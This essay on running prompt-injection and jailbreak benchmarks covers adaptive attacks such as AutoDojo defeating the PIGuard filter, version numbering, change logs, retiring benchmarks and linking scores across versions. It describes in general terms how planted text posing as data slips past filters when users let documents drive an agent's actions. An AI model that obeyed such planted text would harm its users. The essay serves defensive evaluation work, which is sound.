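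The tests used three of AgentDojo's environments, with 389 security cases, and five of the smaller, cheaper models. Attack success rates changed most against PIGuard, a filter that scores each sentence and deletes those that look like injected instructions. AgentDojo's standard static attack never succeeded against it. AutoDojo's success rate was 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini and between 0.8% and 10.5% on the other four models.

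The success rate was higher when the user let the content that the agent reads determine the action, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, 64% of attacks on these "action-open" tasks succeeded against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues later re-sorted the tasks, which reduced the number of action-open cases from 42 to 24 and the success rate to 54.2%. The rate was 31.1% when the user named the action but left some details open, and 17.3% when the request specified everything. With only 24 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 54.2% is about 35% to 72% if the cases are treated as independent. Several share the same user task, so the true interval is probably wider. A plausible reason for the pattern is that when the user has asked the agent to follow whatever a document says, planted text can pass as ordinary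 data, and a filter that looks for instructions may find nothing to delete.

PIGuard also made the agent less useful. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of the tasks on its own and 43.9% with the filter. On travel tasks the rate fell from 65% to 25%, because the filter deleted hotel reviews and descriptions that the agent needed. On banking tasks the filter didn't make the agent less useful, but it gave little protection, since AutoDojo succeeded in 56.3% of cases with the filter and 67.4% without it.

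Adaptive attacks also defeated most of the twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025, so the problem extends well beyond one filter.

### Reporting static and adaptive results together

The table shows results from AutoDojo for GPT-4o-mini with no defence and with eight of the ten defences in the revised paper. The last column gives the possible range for the share of cases in which at least one of the two attacks succeeds. This range follows from the other figures, because the share can't be lower than the higher of the two success rates or higher than their sum.

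| Defence | Type | Tasks completed without attack | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Either attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 58.6% to 100% |
| PromptGuard | filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 54.2% to 100% |
| DataFilter | filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 33.4% to 46.0% |
| PIGuard | filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% to 22.6% |
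| Progent | limits actions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% to 15.9% |
| DRIFT | limits actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% to 9.0% |
| ROPE | limits actions | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 6.4% to 10.8% |
| CaMeL | limits actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard ties with CaMeL for first place on static score, but on adaptive score it falls behind all four defences that limit what the agent may do or which sources it may use for the details of an action. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks, a loss that attack success rates don't show. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and treat only large gaps as findings, so the differences between Progent, DRIFT and ROPE are too small to rank them.

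With no defence, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Ma and colleagues required the attacker to return a new text, even if one of its starting texts worked better, to measure what the adaptation added. A real attacker would use whichever worked, so a benchmark should count a defence as failing a case if either attack succeeds. It should also allow the same number of attempts against every defence.

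The results need a row for the system without a defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so even a useless defence would have scored almost perfectly. Ma and colleagues suspect that newer models were trained on AgentDojo's published attacks. Maintainers should test defences on at least one system that the attacks can beat when it is undefended.

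### Can adaptive scores be ranked?

If each defence faces attacks designed specifically for it, a low attack success rate may mean that the defence is strong or that the tester didn't try very hard. An early version of the RobustBench website raised this objection, adding that adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized". This is a good reason not to rank defences by the results of separate expert attacks. But as PIGuard shows, a static ranking can be consistent and still put the wrong defence first.

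A maintainer can avoid much of the problem by testing every defence against the same attacker model, with the same instructions, starting attacks, feedback and budget. The attacker will write different attacks for different defences, but every score will still measure how often the same attacker succeeds with the same budget.

The attacker model becomes part of the benchmark and needs a version number, as the judge does. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that more capable attacker models wrote more effective injections, while models with more safety training sometimes refused to write them. Replacing the attacker model could therefore change every score on the leaderboard. An open-weight attacker is safer because no provider can withdraw or alter it. Hofer and colleagues also found that attacks optimised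 on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so optimising attacks against a cheaper model is not an adequate substitute for optimising them against the real target.

No single unit measures the attacker's whole budget. Six rounds in AutoDojo can involve many more than six runs of the agent, because the harness tries each text on several user tasks. A human expert may need few queries but several hours. A maintainer should publish the number of rounds, the number of runs of the target system, the computation used by helper models and any expert time. More rounds don't always make an attack stronger. Croce and Hein found that a common attack on classifiers stopped improving after a few steps, no matter how many more it was allowed. Publishing the success rate after each round shows whether the attack was still improving when the budget ran out. If it was, a larger budget would probably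 have given a higher rate.

Testing every defence against the same attacker can still favour some kinds of defence. AutoDojo rewrites the planted text but keeps the attacker's goal fixed, and Ma and colleagues say that the natural way to get past defences that limit actions is to change the goal to resemble something the user might want. The low attack success rates against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE may partly reflect this fixed goal. Giving the attacker the defence's internal scores didn't help much, so a lack of feedback is a less likely explanation.

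The benchmark also needs attacks by experts who are free to choose their methods. Tramèr and colleagues would probably call only these attacks adaptive. The experts' results belong in a separate column that lists the highest success rate anyone has found and the time spent, or notes that no expert has attacked the defence yet. The common attacker's results can decide the ranking, while the expert results show readers when a highly ranked defence has already been broken.

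### What to require before accepting a defence

Acceptance should depend on how complete the evidence is, not on how good the score is. A weak defence with a full record is useful to readers, whereas an impressive score that nobody can check is not. A maintainer can ask for the following:

- Code that the maintainer can run, with the exact versions of all models and filters. For a hosted defence, this means access to a fixed version. Until the maintainer has reproduced the result, the entry is marked "unverified", with a date on which it will be removed.
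- A threat model, including whether the attacker knows which defence is in place and whether the defence is supposed to withstand repeated attempts.
- Results on the current static attack set, with and without the defence, on the same target system.
- Results from the common adaptive attacker, run on the final version of the defence, with the full budget and the success rate after each round.
- At least one adaptive attack by people who did not design the defence, with the hours they spent and a short account of what they tried. If this is missing, the entry should say so.
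- The over-refusal rate on harmless requests for a chatbot, or the share of user tasks completed with and without attacks for an agent. Each figure needs the same system without the defence for comparison.
- A date for retesting.

The retest date matters because a defence's score can go out of date even when its code hasn't changed. For agent defences, a quarterly retest in step with the planned prompt injection competitions would be reasonable. A defence should be retested sooner if it or the model it protects changes, if there is a new version of the common attacker, or if there is a credible report that someone has broken it. If the retest date passes without a new test, the maintainer can keep showing the old score with its date but remove the entry from the current ranking.

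## Numbering versions, recording changes and retiring a benchmark

Readers can see from the date next to an old score when someone ran the test, but not what the test contained, which can change quickly. Debenedetti and colleagues issued 36 software releases of AgentDojo between mid-2024 and about August 2025. Some only added support for another model, while others corrected the programs that check whether an attack has worked. A good version number lets readers tell these kinds of release apart without reading the code.

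### What each kind of change does to old scores

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 AI tests, hosted by the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Task Versioning* policy gives each test a version made up of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could make new scores incomparable with earlier ones, and the letter advances when a change could break the commands that people use to run the test. Scores from 3-A and 3-B are therefore comparable, but scores from 3-B and 4-B may not be.

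Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes a way to number versions by how much work it takes to update results after a change. Terminal-Bench measures what AI agents can do, not how well they resist attack. Its maintainers call a change a "patch" if they can reuse old results, "minor" if they only have to regrade saved outputs, and "major" if they have to run the agents again. The largest change to any task determines whether the benchmark gets a new patch, minor or major version, and each leaderboard belongs to one version.

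The amount of work a change requires doesn't determine whether new scores can be compared with old ones. A maintainer who adds an attack has to run only that attack, but the share of goals achieved by at least one attack is then calculated over more attacks than before. Repairing a faulty tool in an agent's simulated calendar may require expensive reruns, but the score then measures what it was always supposed to measure. Under the rule proposed here, the version number shows whether scores are comparable, and the change log records the work required.

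It builds on the three choices that define a success rate: the success criterion, the range of goals and the attacker's conditions. For a version such as 3.2.1:

- The first number rises when a change alters one of those choices or the list of attacks. This starts a new series.
- The second number rises when the maintainer corrects an error in the measurement and recalculates every result that it affected.
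- The third number rises when no result can change.

Readers can then compare two scores directly if the first two parts of their version numbers match. If only the second part differs, they should look up the recalculated score. If the first part differs, the scores belong to different series, and only anchor systems can link them.

| What changes | Old results | Number that rises |
|---|---|---|
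| Instructions for users, speed, support for another provider | keep | third |
| A check or judge that misapplied the success criterion | rescore saved outputs | second |
| A fault in the harness or in an agent's tools or data | rerun the affected cases | second |
| A few broken prompts removed, with the same range of goals | recalculate without them | second |
| Attacks, or whole categories of goals, added or removed | keep in the old series | first |
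| Success criterion, aggregation rule or number of tries | keep in the old series | first |
| Temperature, reply length or time limit for all systems | keep in the old series | first |

When a benchmark gets a new judge, the maintainer raises only the second number if the success criterion stays the same and all the stored replies can be rescored. Results that nobody can recalculate, perhaps because a provider has withdrawn the model, stay under the old version number. A benchmark that keeps adding attacks will soon reach a high first number, which is appropriate because the meaning of its scores keeps changing.

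### AgentDojo's two version numbers

AgentDojo has separate version numbers for its software and its tests. *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, a page on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists software releases from 0.1.0 to 0.1.34. Release 0.1.9 repaired the travel tasks and introduced "a new benchmark minor version". In the next two releases, the developers reran the travel tasks on Google's Gemini models and added missing travel results. This matches the proposed rule, because the developers corrected an error, raised the version number of the tests and reran only the affected tasks.

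Later releases made similar repairs:

- 0.1.15 corrected the checks for two attacker goals in the simulated office. One of them could record a failure when the agent had in fact carried out the attacker's instructions.
- 0.1.16 changed some checks in the banking environment.
- 0.1.21 fixed several faulty checks that a user had found.
- 0.1.25 repaired a calendar tool that set the wrong end time when the user hadn't given one.
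- 0.1.30 fixed problems in "Benchmark v1.2".

Small repairs like these can matter because each check covers many cases. The original benchmark paired every office goal with 40 user tasks, so two faulty checks covered 80 of its 629 cases. At worst, they could have shifted the overall success rate by 12.7 percentage points. The real effect was probably much smaller, because the fault arose only in unusual cases.

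Under the proposed rule, each of these repairs raises the second number. But only the travel repair's release note announces a new benchmark version, even though the benchmark later reached 1.2.1. Someone who finds a score labelled "AgentDojo 0.1.20" therefore has to check the code to find out which tests produced it. The numbering has also had errors. Release 0.1.22 fixed inconsistencies in the benchmark version, but the next release was numbered 1.1.23 instead of 0.1.23, so its number looks like a benchmark version. Publishing both numbers, each with its name, would prevent most of this confusion.

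Some repairs affect only one model. Release 0.1.26, for example, dealt with invalid function names that Claude 3.5 Haiku produced and Anthropic's API rejected. After such a repair, a maintainer needs to rerun only the affected model, which the change log should name.

### Different tests under nearly the same name

In February 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, first published *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a fork of AgentDojo (a separate copy that other people develop further). The institute fixed bugs, added new attacker goals and a terminal environment, removed some low-quality tasks, and connected the benchmark to Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. AgentDojo's developers later adopted most of the bug fixes and the data-theft goals.

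Inspect Evals also has its own adaptation of Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark. It keeps all tasks at benchmark version 1.2.1 and can't run earlier ones. Its office environment has 14 attacker goals, compared with six in the original paper. Unless the user chooses otherwise, it also replaces that environment with a larger one that includes the US institute's terminal tasks. If every user task meets every goal in its environment, as in the original, the three tests compare as follows:

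| Test | Office cases | All cases | Office share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AgentDojo | 40 × 6 = 240 | 629 | 38% |
| Inspect Evals, without terminal tasks | 40 × 14 = 560 | 944 | 59% |
| Inspect Evals, standard setting | 42 × 15 = 630 | 1,014 | 62% |

This shift alone can change the average attack success rate. Suppose attacks on a system succeed in 20% of office cases and 60% of all others. The overall rate would be 44.7% on the original test and 36.3% on the Inspect Evals version without terminal tasks, even though the rate within each environment is the same in both versions.

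AgentDojo's own leaderboard and Inspect Evals report different success rates for the same attack on the same models. For the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the rate is 47.69% on the leaderboard and 31.4% in Inspect Evals. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates are 7.31% and 8.5%. The leaderboard figures match 300 and 46 successes in 629 cases, while the standard errors in Inspect Evals fit a run of roughly 950 to 1,000 cases. With samples this large, a gap of 16 points can't be due to chance. The added goals probably account for part of it, but Inspect Evals also uses its own software to run the agent, and the tasks had been repaired in the meantime. No fixed correction would convert one set of scores into the other, because GPT-4o's rate is lower in Inspect Evals and Claude's is slightly higher.

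The adaptation has another version number, 2-A, dating from February 2026. The only explanation in its change log is a move to the new numbering scheme. A fork or adaptation should have a distinct name and its own version number, and its maintainers should state which version of the original they started from and list every task they add, change or leave out.

### How the rule works for other benchmarks

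Inspect Evals' version policy doesn't distinguish corrections from changes in what a test measures. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives two examples from MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions. Version 3-A skipped a competition that was no longer available, version 4-B raised a time limit to six minutes, and both changes raised the comparability number. Under the rule proposed here, skipping the competition would raise only the second number, because a maintainer can recalculate old scores without it. Raising the time limit would start a new series, because agents may do better with more time and a maintainer can't calculate the difference from old runs.

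The collection's software has a separate version number, which is a poor guide to whether scores are comparable. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes a correction to the scoring as a patch, the smallest kind of software change, even though the same correction can raise a test's comparability number. People who install a patch may therefore get scores that they can't compare with earlier ones.

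SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, uses dates as version numbers. SORRY-Bench (2025), the March 2025 version, removed the category "Impersonation" because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less complied. That left 440 basic requests, ten in each of 44 categories. A model that complies with 30% of those 440 requests and with all ten impersonation requests would have a compliance rate of 31.6% before the change and 30.0% after it. This small difference could change the order of two closely ranked models, and it makes nearly every model look slightly safer.

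Dates are easy to understand, and SORRY-Bench puts them in its data file names. The documentation for PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems, names the March 2025 version, so users know which version they are running. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page lists 450 items, which suggests that it covers the older set. But a date doesn't show whether two versions are comparable, so SORRY-Bench could add a series number to the date.

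The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark has had versions 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, but version 0.7 contained only the attack taxonomy. MLCommons said in its announcement of 0.7, "This is not a Benchmark release". Giving the taxonomy a separate name and number would have made that obvious. Version 1.0 changed the attacks and much else, so it began a new series.

For version 1.1, Maple and colleagues plan to take seed prompts from MLCommons' private set instead of its public one, redesign the judge and add attacks. Numbering it 1.1 implies a small update, but under the proposed rule these changes would make it version 2.0.

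MLCommons' grades also depend on a reference system, which is the second-best small model on plain prompts. MLCommons divides the graded system's rate of unsafe replies by the reference's rate. If the system has 20% unsafe replies and the reference has 10%, the ratio is 2 and the grade is "Fair". If a new reference has 15%, the ratio drops to 1.33 and the grade rises to "Good", although the system's replies are the same. The reference system therefore has to stay fixed within a series.

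In its scoring standard, now at version 1.4, MLCommons keeps the scoring scales and the threshold for a violation in separate documents. If it changes only the threshold, it can recalculate old verdicts, but the recalculated verdicts belong in a new series because the success criterion has changed.

### What to write in the change log

A useful entry covers what changed, why, which results it affected and by how much. Here is one for an invented agent benchmark:

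> Version 3.2.0 (14 September 2026) changes the check for office goal 4 so that it accepts an email that ends with a signature. The old check required an exact match and missed some successful attacks. The change affects 40 of the 629 cases on every system. We rescored the saved logs of 11 of the 12 systems. System F's logs are incomplete and its provider has withdrawn it, so its score stays under version 3.1. Attack success rates rose by 0 to 1.9 percentage points, with a mean of 0.6, and the ranking did not change. The user tasks, attacks, number of tries and model settings are unchanged.

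When maintainers record a change to a benchmark, they often leave out its effect on scores. The MLE-Bench entry for the longer time limit, for example, doesn't include it. Yet someone who has already cited an old score mainly wants to know whether the change affected scores enough to matter.

Each published result also needs its own record, because a version number can't capture everything about a particular run. At a minimum, it should contain:

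| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | 3.2.0 | identifies the tasks, attacks and rules |
| Judge version | judge 4, instructions of 2 May 2026 | a new judge can change verdicts on the same replies |
| Harness commit | 9f3c2e1 | identifies the exact code, even if a release has the wrong number |
| Model identifier | the provider's full dated name and, if public, the model file | hosts may use one name for several versions |
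| Date of the run | 20 September 2026 | a provider may change a hosted model without renaming it |

A commit is a saved state of a program's code with a unique identifier. If the benchmark uses fixed checks instead of a judge, the benchmark version covers them. Maple and colleagues also record the sampling settings, prompt templates and software versions, and note any model that needed different settings from the rest. Ideally, the harness records all this automatically. Inspect Evals logs the test version and the versions of its main software packages for every run.

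People who quote a benchmark score need to say which version it came from. MLCommons requires anyone who states a grade from AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, to include the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested and the date they looked up the result.

### Keeping the benchmark working

Even an unchanged benchmark needs upkeep, because the software around it changes. The best evidence on how well maintainers manage this is *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, in which Chu and colleagues tried to run 31 safety benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Seven had no code to run. The published percentages imply that 21 of the other 24 could be made to work within four hours, but only 12, or 39% of all 31, worked without modification. Five of the 31 had flawless installation instructions. Testers who knew the field took about two hours on average to get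 the code working and run it, counting only their better result.

Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement over the period. This is weak evidence that nothing improved, because the earliest half-year had only two benchmarks and the latest only three, and the study ends in November 2024. It found that benchmark developers updated their code more often than other researchers in the same fields. Neither code quality nor upkeep correlated significantly with how often other papers cited a benchmark, so a widely cited benchmark may be poorly maintained.

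A common fault arose when OpenAI changed the commands in its programming library in a major update. Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used this library, and the change caused problems in six. Four used the old commands without specifying which version of the library they needed. The other two mixed old and new commands, so no version of the library would work. One of the two testers fixed such faults by rewriting the commands. The other added code to translate them or altered the library itself. Both repairs worked, but they left the testers with slightly different programs.

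Fixing the version of every library prevents this failure. A container also packages the program with everything else it needs to run, but only one of the benchmarks offered a container. AgentDojo's main settings file gives only minimum versions for many libraries, such as version 1.0.0 or later of OpenAI's. A separate file fixes the exact versions of 227 packages, so users who want to reproduce a result are better off installing from that file.

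Maintainers should also test the checks before each release. Terminal-Bench runs one scripted agent that solves the task and must get full marks, and another that does nothing and must get none. For a prompt injection benchmark, the first agent would carry out the attacker's goal, and the check should report a successful attack. Trying several ways of reaching the goal would make this test more likely to find faults like the one in AgentDojo's office checks.

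Release records help show how well a benchmark is maintained, but they need careful reading. Debenedetti and colleagues closed reported issues in AgentDojo after an average of 18 days, which suggests active maintenance. But one developer submitted 39 of the 75 proposed code changes, so the project may depend heavily on that person. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of jailbreakbench* lists only four releases of JailbreakBench. The last, version 1.0.0 from about mid-2024, moved the dataset to another site and added judges and defences.

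JailbreakBench has gone two years without a release, which may mean that nobody maintains it or that its developers are keeping the test stable, one of their original aims. A maintainer can make the difference clear by rerunning a small example every few months and publishing the date it last worked.

### When to retire a benchmark

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, has retired its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which ranked models by how many seriously harmful replies they gave to 1,000 prompts written by ten full-time testers. The company now lists it under "Legacy" with the notice "Deprecated (as of January 2025)". Readers can still find out how the test worked and know not to treat it as current. But the notice doesn't give a reason or name a replacement, so they can't tell whether the prompts had leaked, the models had become too good at refusing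 them, or Scale AI had retired it for some other reason.

Several signs suggest that a benchmark is no longer useful:

- **It no longer separates current systems.** In Stanford's analysis of SORRY-Bench, 8 of 31 models had the same verdict on every item they answered, so the test couldn't measure how far apart those models were. Stanford AIMS Lab marks the benchmark as saturated.
- **Systems have learned the test.** They do much better on its published prompts than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.
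- **The threat model is out of date.** A benchmark of single messages to a chatbot is weak evidence about an agent that reads email and makes payments.
- **The judge no longer works.** It makes too many errors on current systems' replies, or its provider has withdrawn it, and nobody has validated a replacement.
- **Nobody looks after it.** Users report faults and get no answer, or have to repair the code before they can run it.

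A low attack success rate isn't enough reason to retire an adversarial benchmark, because the attacks may be out of date while the tasks are still useful. AutoDojo, for example, reused AgentDojo's tasks to expose a weakness in PIGuard that the standard attack had missed. In such cases, the maintainer should retire the old attack and start a new series with the same tasks. New prompts or a new judge can also make a benchmark useful again if someone is willing to do the work. If nobody is, it's better to close the leaderboard than to keep accepting unchecked results.

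Retiring a benchmark shouldn't mean deleting it, because papers and company reports will go on citing its scores. The maintainer should stop accepting new results, mark every page as retired and keep the old web addresses working. The archive should contain:

- the final version number, the date of retirement, the reason and any successor
- the final scores, each with its full record
- the code with exact library versions, preferably in a container
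- the saved replies, agent logs and verdicts, so that researchers can rescore them later
- the judge's instructions, its model file if the licence allows, and the human labels used to test it
- the complete change log, including known faults that nobody fixed

Some of this material could help attackers, so parts of the archive may need restricted access. The maintainer should then name an organisation that will handle access requests, since the original team may no longer exist when someone wants to check a score.

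## Comparing scores across versions

Between October 2025 and October 2026, the average Resilience Gap on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark fell from 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. The gap is how much the rate of unsafe replies rises when jailbreak attacks are applied to plain prompts. Maple and colleagues warn that the fall isn't direct evidence of safer models, because version 1.0 tested different systems and used a different judge and different seed prompts and attacks. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier version.

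| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Seed prompts | 1,200 on 12 hazards | 264 on 11 hazards |
| Attacks | at least 19 | 11 with published results |
| Violations that the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe replies that the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Unsafe replies to plain prompts | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Unsafe replies under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |

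The two tests differ a great deal even without an attack. On plain prompts about violent crime, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 24.8% in version 0.5 to 1.56% in version 1.0. Models may have improved, but version 1.0 also favoured prompts that most systems answer safely, which lowers the rate by design.

The average gap also depends on the mix of systems tested. In version 1.0, the three models with up to 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 points, slightly more than the overall average a year earlier. The five larger models averaged about zero. Nobody outside MLCommons can check whether version 0.5 had a similar mix, because Goel and colleagues kept its systems anonymous. They had tried to test as many open-weight models as time and money allowed, and skipped any that failed to run.

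The choice of attacks could have widened or narrowed the gap. Goel and colleagues found that two attacks had a large effect on the overall score, while the weakest had almost none and diluted the average. The published figures don't show whether the models became safer, stayed the same or became weaker.

### Rerunning old systems on the new version

The most direct remedy is to run some old systems on the new test. Suppose attacks succeed against an old system 40% of the time on version 1 and 58% on version 2, and against its successor 10% of the time on version 2. Someone who has only the first and last figures sees a fall of 30 points. With all three, the fall splits into two parts:

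10% − 40% = (10% − 58%) + (58% − 40%) = −48 + 18 points.

The successor does 48 points better than its predecessor on the same test, but comparing scores across versions shows an improvement of only 30 points because the attacks in version 2 are stronger. If they were weaker than those in version 1, the comparison would overstate the improvement.

Real changes between models are often so small that a new test can mask them or produce a similar shift in scores. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on unchanged trust benchmarks. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points between generations, compared with the 2.2 points expected under a rough model of chance. The newer model did worse in 19 of the 40 comparisons, so when scores are missing, a maintainer can't assume that newer models are safer.

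Rerunning a system on a fixed list of attacks needs little computation. MLCommons' version 1.0 has 264 seeds and eleven attacks. If every attack runs on every seed, testing one more system takes 264 × 12 = 3,168 replies, including replies to the plain prompts. Testing takes much more work when people or an adaptive attacker must attack each system afresh.

A benchmark that picks its systems by popularity will drop older ones unless the maintainer makes an exception. MLCommons ranks systems by recent downloads, which keeps the results relevant but doesn't guarantee that any system will appear in the next release. Anchor systems, which are retested in each version so that scores can be compared, need to be included regardless of how few people still use them.

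### Linking two versions through anchor systems

Rerunning an old system gives its score on the new test, but sometimes a reader needs a new system's score on the old one. For example, a company may accept only systems with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 6% on version 1, but have a candidate tested only on version 2.

Anchor systems can provide an estimate. In an invented example, the ASR against anchor A rises from 20% on version 1 to 35% on version 2, and the ASR against anchor B rises from 40% to 58%. The new system has an ASR of 10% on version 2. Subtracting the average rise of 16.5 points would give −6.5%, which is impossible. Linking methods usually work with log-odds instead. The log-odds of a rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The shifts are then

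- anchor A: ln(0.35/0.65) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −0.62 + 1.39 = 0.77
- anchor B: ln(0.58/0.42) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 0.32 + 0.41 = 0.73

The average shift is about 0.75. The new system's log-odds on version 2 are ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20. Subtracting the shift gives −2.95, which corresponds to a rate of

1/(1 + e^2.95) ≈ 5%.

So the candidate seems to meet the company's limit, but not with much certainty. Assuming a common shift, and 264 goals per version with one independent try per goal, the 95% interval for the estimate is about 3% to 8%.

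Now add anchor C, whose ASR goes from 5% to 45%. Its developer had trained it to resist the attacks in version 1, and the new attacks get past that training. Its shift is

ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.05/0.95) = −0.20 + 2.94 = 2.74.

With 264 goals, this shift differs from the average of the other two by about six standard errors, which is too much to be due to chance. The new system's estimated rate on version 1 drops to 2.6% if the maintainer averages all three shifts, and to 0.7% if the maintainer uses only anchor C.

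Discarding anchor C as an outlier would be right if the new system's developer had never trained it on the old attacks. If the developer had, the new system probably resembles C, and 0.7% is a better guess at what it would have scored. Outsiders rarely know which is true. The problem is realistic, since AgentDojo's standard attack almost never worked on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, and AutoDojo suggests that newer models may have been trained on it. When the anchors disagree this much, the maintainer should publish each anchor's shift separately and say that no single conversion works.

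A good way to check any link is to run a few new systems on the old version, provided that version and its judge still work. If the link predicts 5% for a system and the old test gives 1%, the system resists the old attacks better than its score on the new ones implies. A maintainer who can run every new system on the old version doesn't need the link. Linking is needed when the old judge is no longer available, the old attacks relied on paid human testers, or the developer of the new system won't allow another run.

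### Item response theory

Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare candidates who took different tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes using either shared questions or shared test-takers as anchors for this comparison. People can seldom answer every question in a large collection, but language models can, so shared test-takers are a more practical anchor for AI benchmarks than for exams.

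Item response theory estimates the properties of the questions and the test-takers together. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) sets out its two-parameter form for models that answer benchmark questions. For an adversarial benchmark, an item can be one seed prompt under one attack, and the model's ability becomes its vulnerability:

Pr(item *j* succeeds against system *i*) = 1/(1 + e^−(*a*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)).

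Here *θ*ᵢ is the vulnerability of system *i*, and *b*ⱼ measures how easily item *j* succeeds in general. The discrimination *a*ⱼ, which can't be negative, sets how strongly the result depends on the system's vulnerability. The link through anchors A and B is a simple case of this model. It treats each whole version as one item with *a* = 1, and the two versions differ by 0.75 in *b*.

If versions 1 and 2 share some items, a maintainer can fit the model to all the results at once, giving each shared item the same *a* and *b* in both versions. Every system then gets a *θ* on one scale, even if it was tested on only one version. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach to put models and capability benchmarks on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common.

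The method is harder to justify for attacks because it assumes that one number describes a system's vulnerability. If that were true, the more vulnerable of two systems would be at least as vulnerable to every item. In the Jailbreak Foundry results, however, attacks that revise their prompts succeeded far more often on GPT-4 than on GPT-5.1, while attacks based on random sampling succeeded slightly more often on GPT-5.1. A maintainer can use a separate *θ* for each family of attacks, but then each family needs its own anchors.

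The model also assumes that results on different items are independent once *θ* is known. Benchmarks break this assumption when they put the same seed through eleven attacks or use one template on hundreds of seeds. The estimates may still be reasonable, but their confidence intervals will be too narrow unless the maintainer accounts for the shared seeds and templates.

The assumption most likely to fail across versions is that an item's discrimination (*a*) and difficulty (*b*) are the same for every system. Once developers train on a published attack, that attack is less likely to work on their models than on models that are equally vulnerable overall but haven't had that training.

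*RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models, then added up to five more models and got almost the same ranking of questions. This is weak evidence that difficulty estimates are stable, because the original 35 models were still included and the ranking could hardly have changed much. Estimating difficulty separately from old and new models would be a tougher test, and a more relevant one for a benchmark with two versions.

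The judge's false alarms keep the measured ASR above zero even for a perfectly safe system, and no value of *θ* in the formula represents that floor well. Exam boards use a third parameter to account for candidates who guess correctly, and a maintainer could use it to account for false alarms. The maintainer would then have to estimate it separately for each judge, using hand-labelled replies.

Most adversarial benchmarks have results from too few systems to fit the full model, which has two parameters per item. Stanford AIMS Lab has published item-by-item results for AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. The results cover 1,081 items and 29 systems, some of which are the same model with different defences. About 74% of the combinations are filled in, which leaves about 21 yes-or-no results per item. MLCommons' version 1.0 has only eight per item, one from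 each system. With so little data, a maintainer can estimate little more than one shift per attack category, and a bad link will show up sooner in a plot of the anchors' shifts than in a complicated model.

### Scoring relative to recent models

A maintainer can also give up on a permanent scale and report how a system compares with others on the current test. garak's *Calibration* explains how the garak scanner does this. Its developers run each probe on a "bag" of recent models, with no more than two from any provider and a range of sizes from about one billion parameters to over 100 billion. A system's Z-score on a probe is

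*Z* = (system's pass rate − mean pass rate of the bag) / standard deviation of the bag,

where the pass rate is 1 − ASR. A score above +1 counts as much better than average and one below −1 as much worse. When the models in the bag all score nearly the same, dividing by their tiny standard deviation would make trivial differences look huge, so garak sets a minimum for it.

A system's Z-score depends on the bag of reference models as well as on the system itself. Suppose a system passes 82% of the attempts on a probe. If the bag has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the Z-score is +1.2. A year later, the developers replace the bag with newer models, which have a mean of 88% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The system's replies are the same, but its Z-score is now −1.2. The new score is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether better-protected models are available,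 but it doesn't mean that the system has become easier to attack. Frequently replacing the bag keeps the comparison current but makes it hard to compare runs, as garak's documentation acknowledges.

A relative score can also make a bad system look good. If the reference models pass only 20% of attempts and a system passes 40%, the system may look excellent even though most attacks still work. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes a partial remedy. The software converts both the pass rate and the Z-score to a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and keeps the lower grade. A system therefore needs both a good pass rate and a good result relative to other models to get a high grade.

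To compute the overall score, garak then takes the harmonic mean of these grades within each of the two most important tiers of probes, and counts the first tier twice as heavily as the second. A harmonic mean gives extra weight to low grades. If a system has nine probes at grade 5 and a new release adds a tenth on which it gets a 1, its harmonic mean drops from 5 to 3.6, while an ordinary average would drop only to 4.6. The documentation states that "No garak score is stable over time" and says scores are expected to worsen with later releases. It tells users to compare overall scores only if they come from the same version and configuration. The software prints a checksum with each score, and two scores with different checksums are not comparable.

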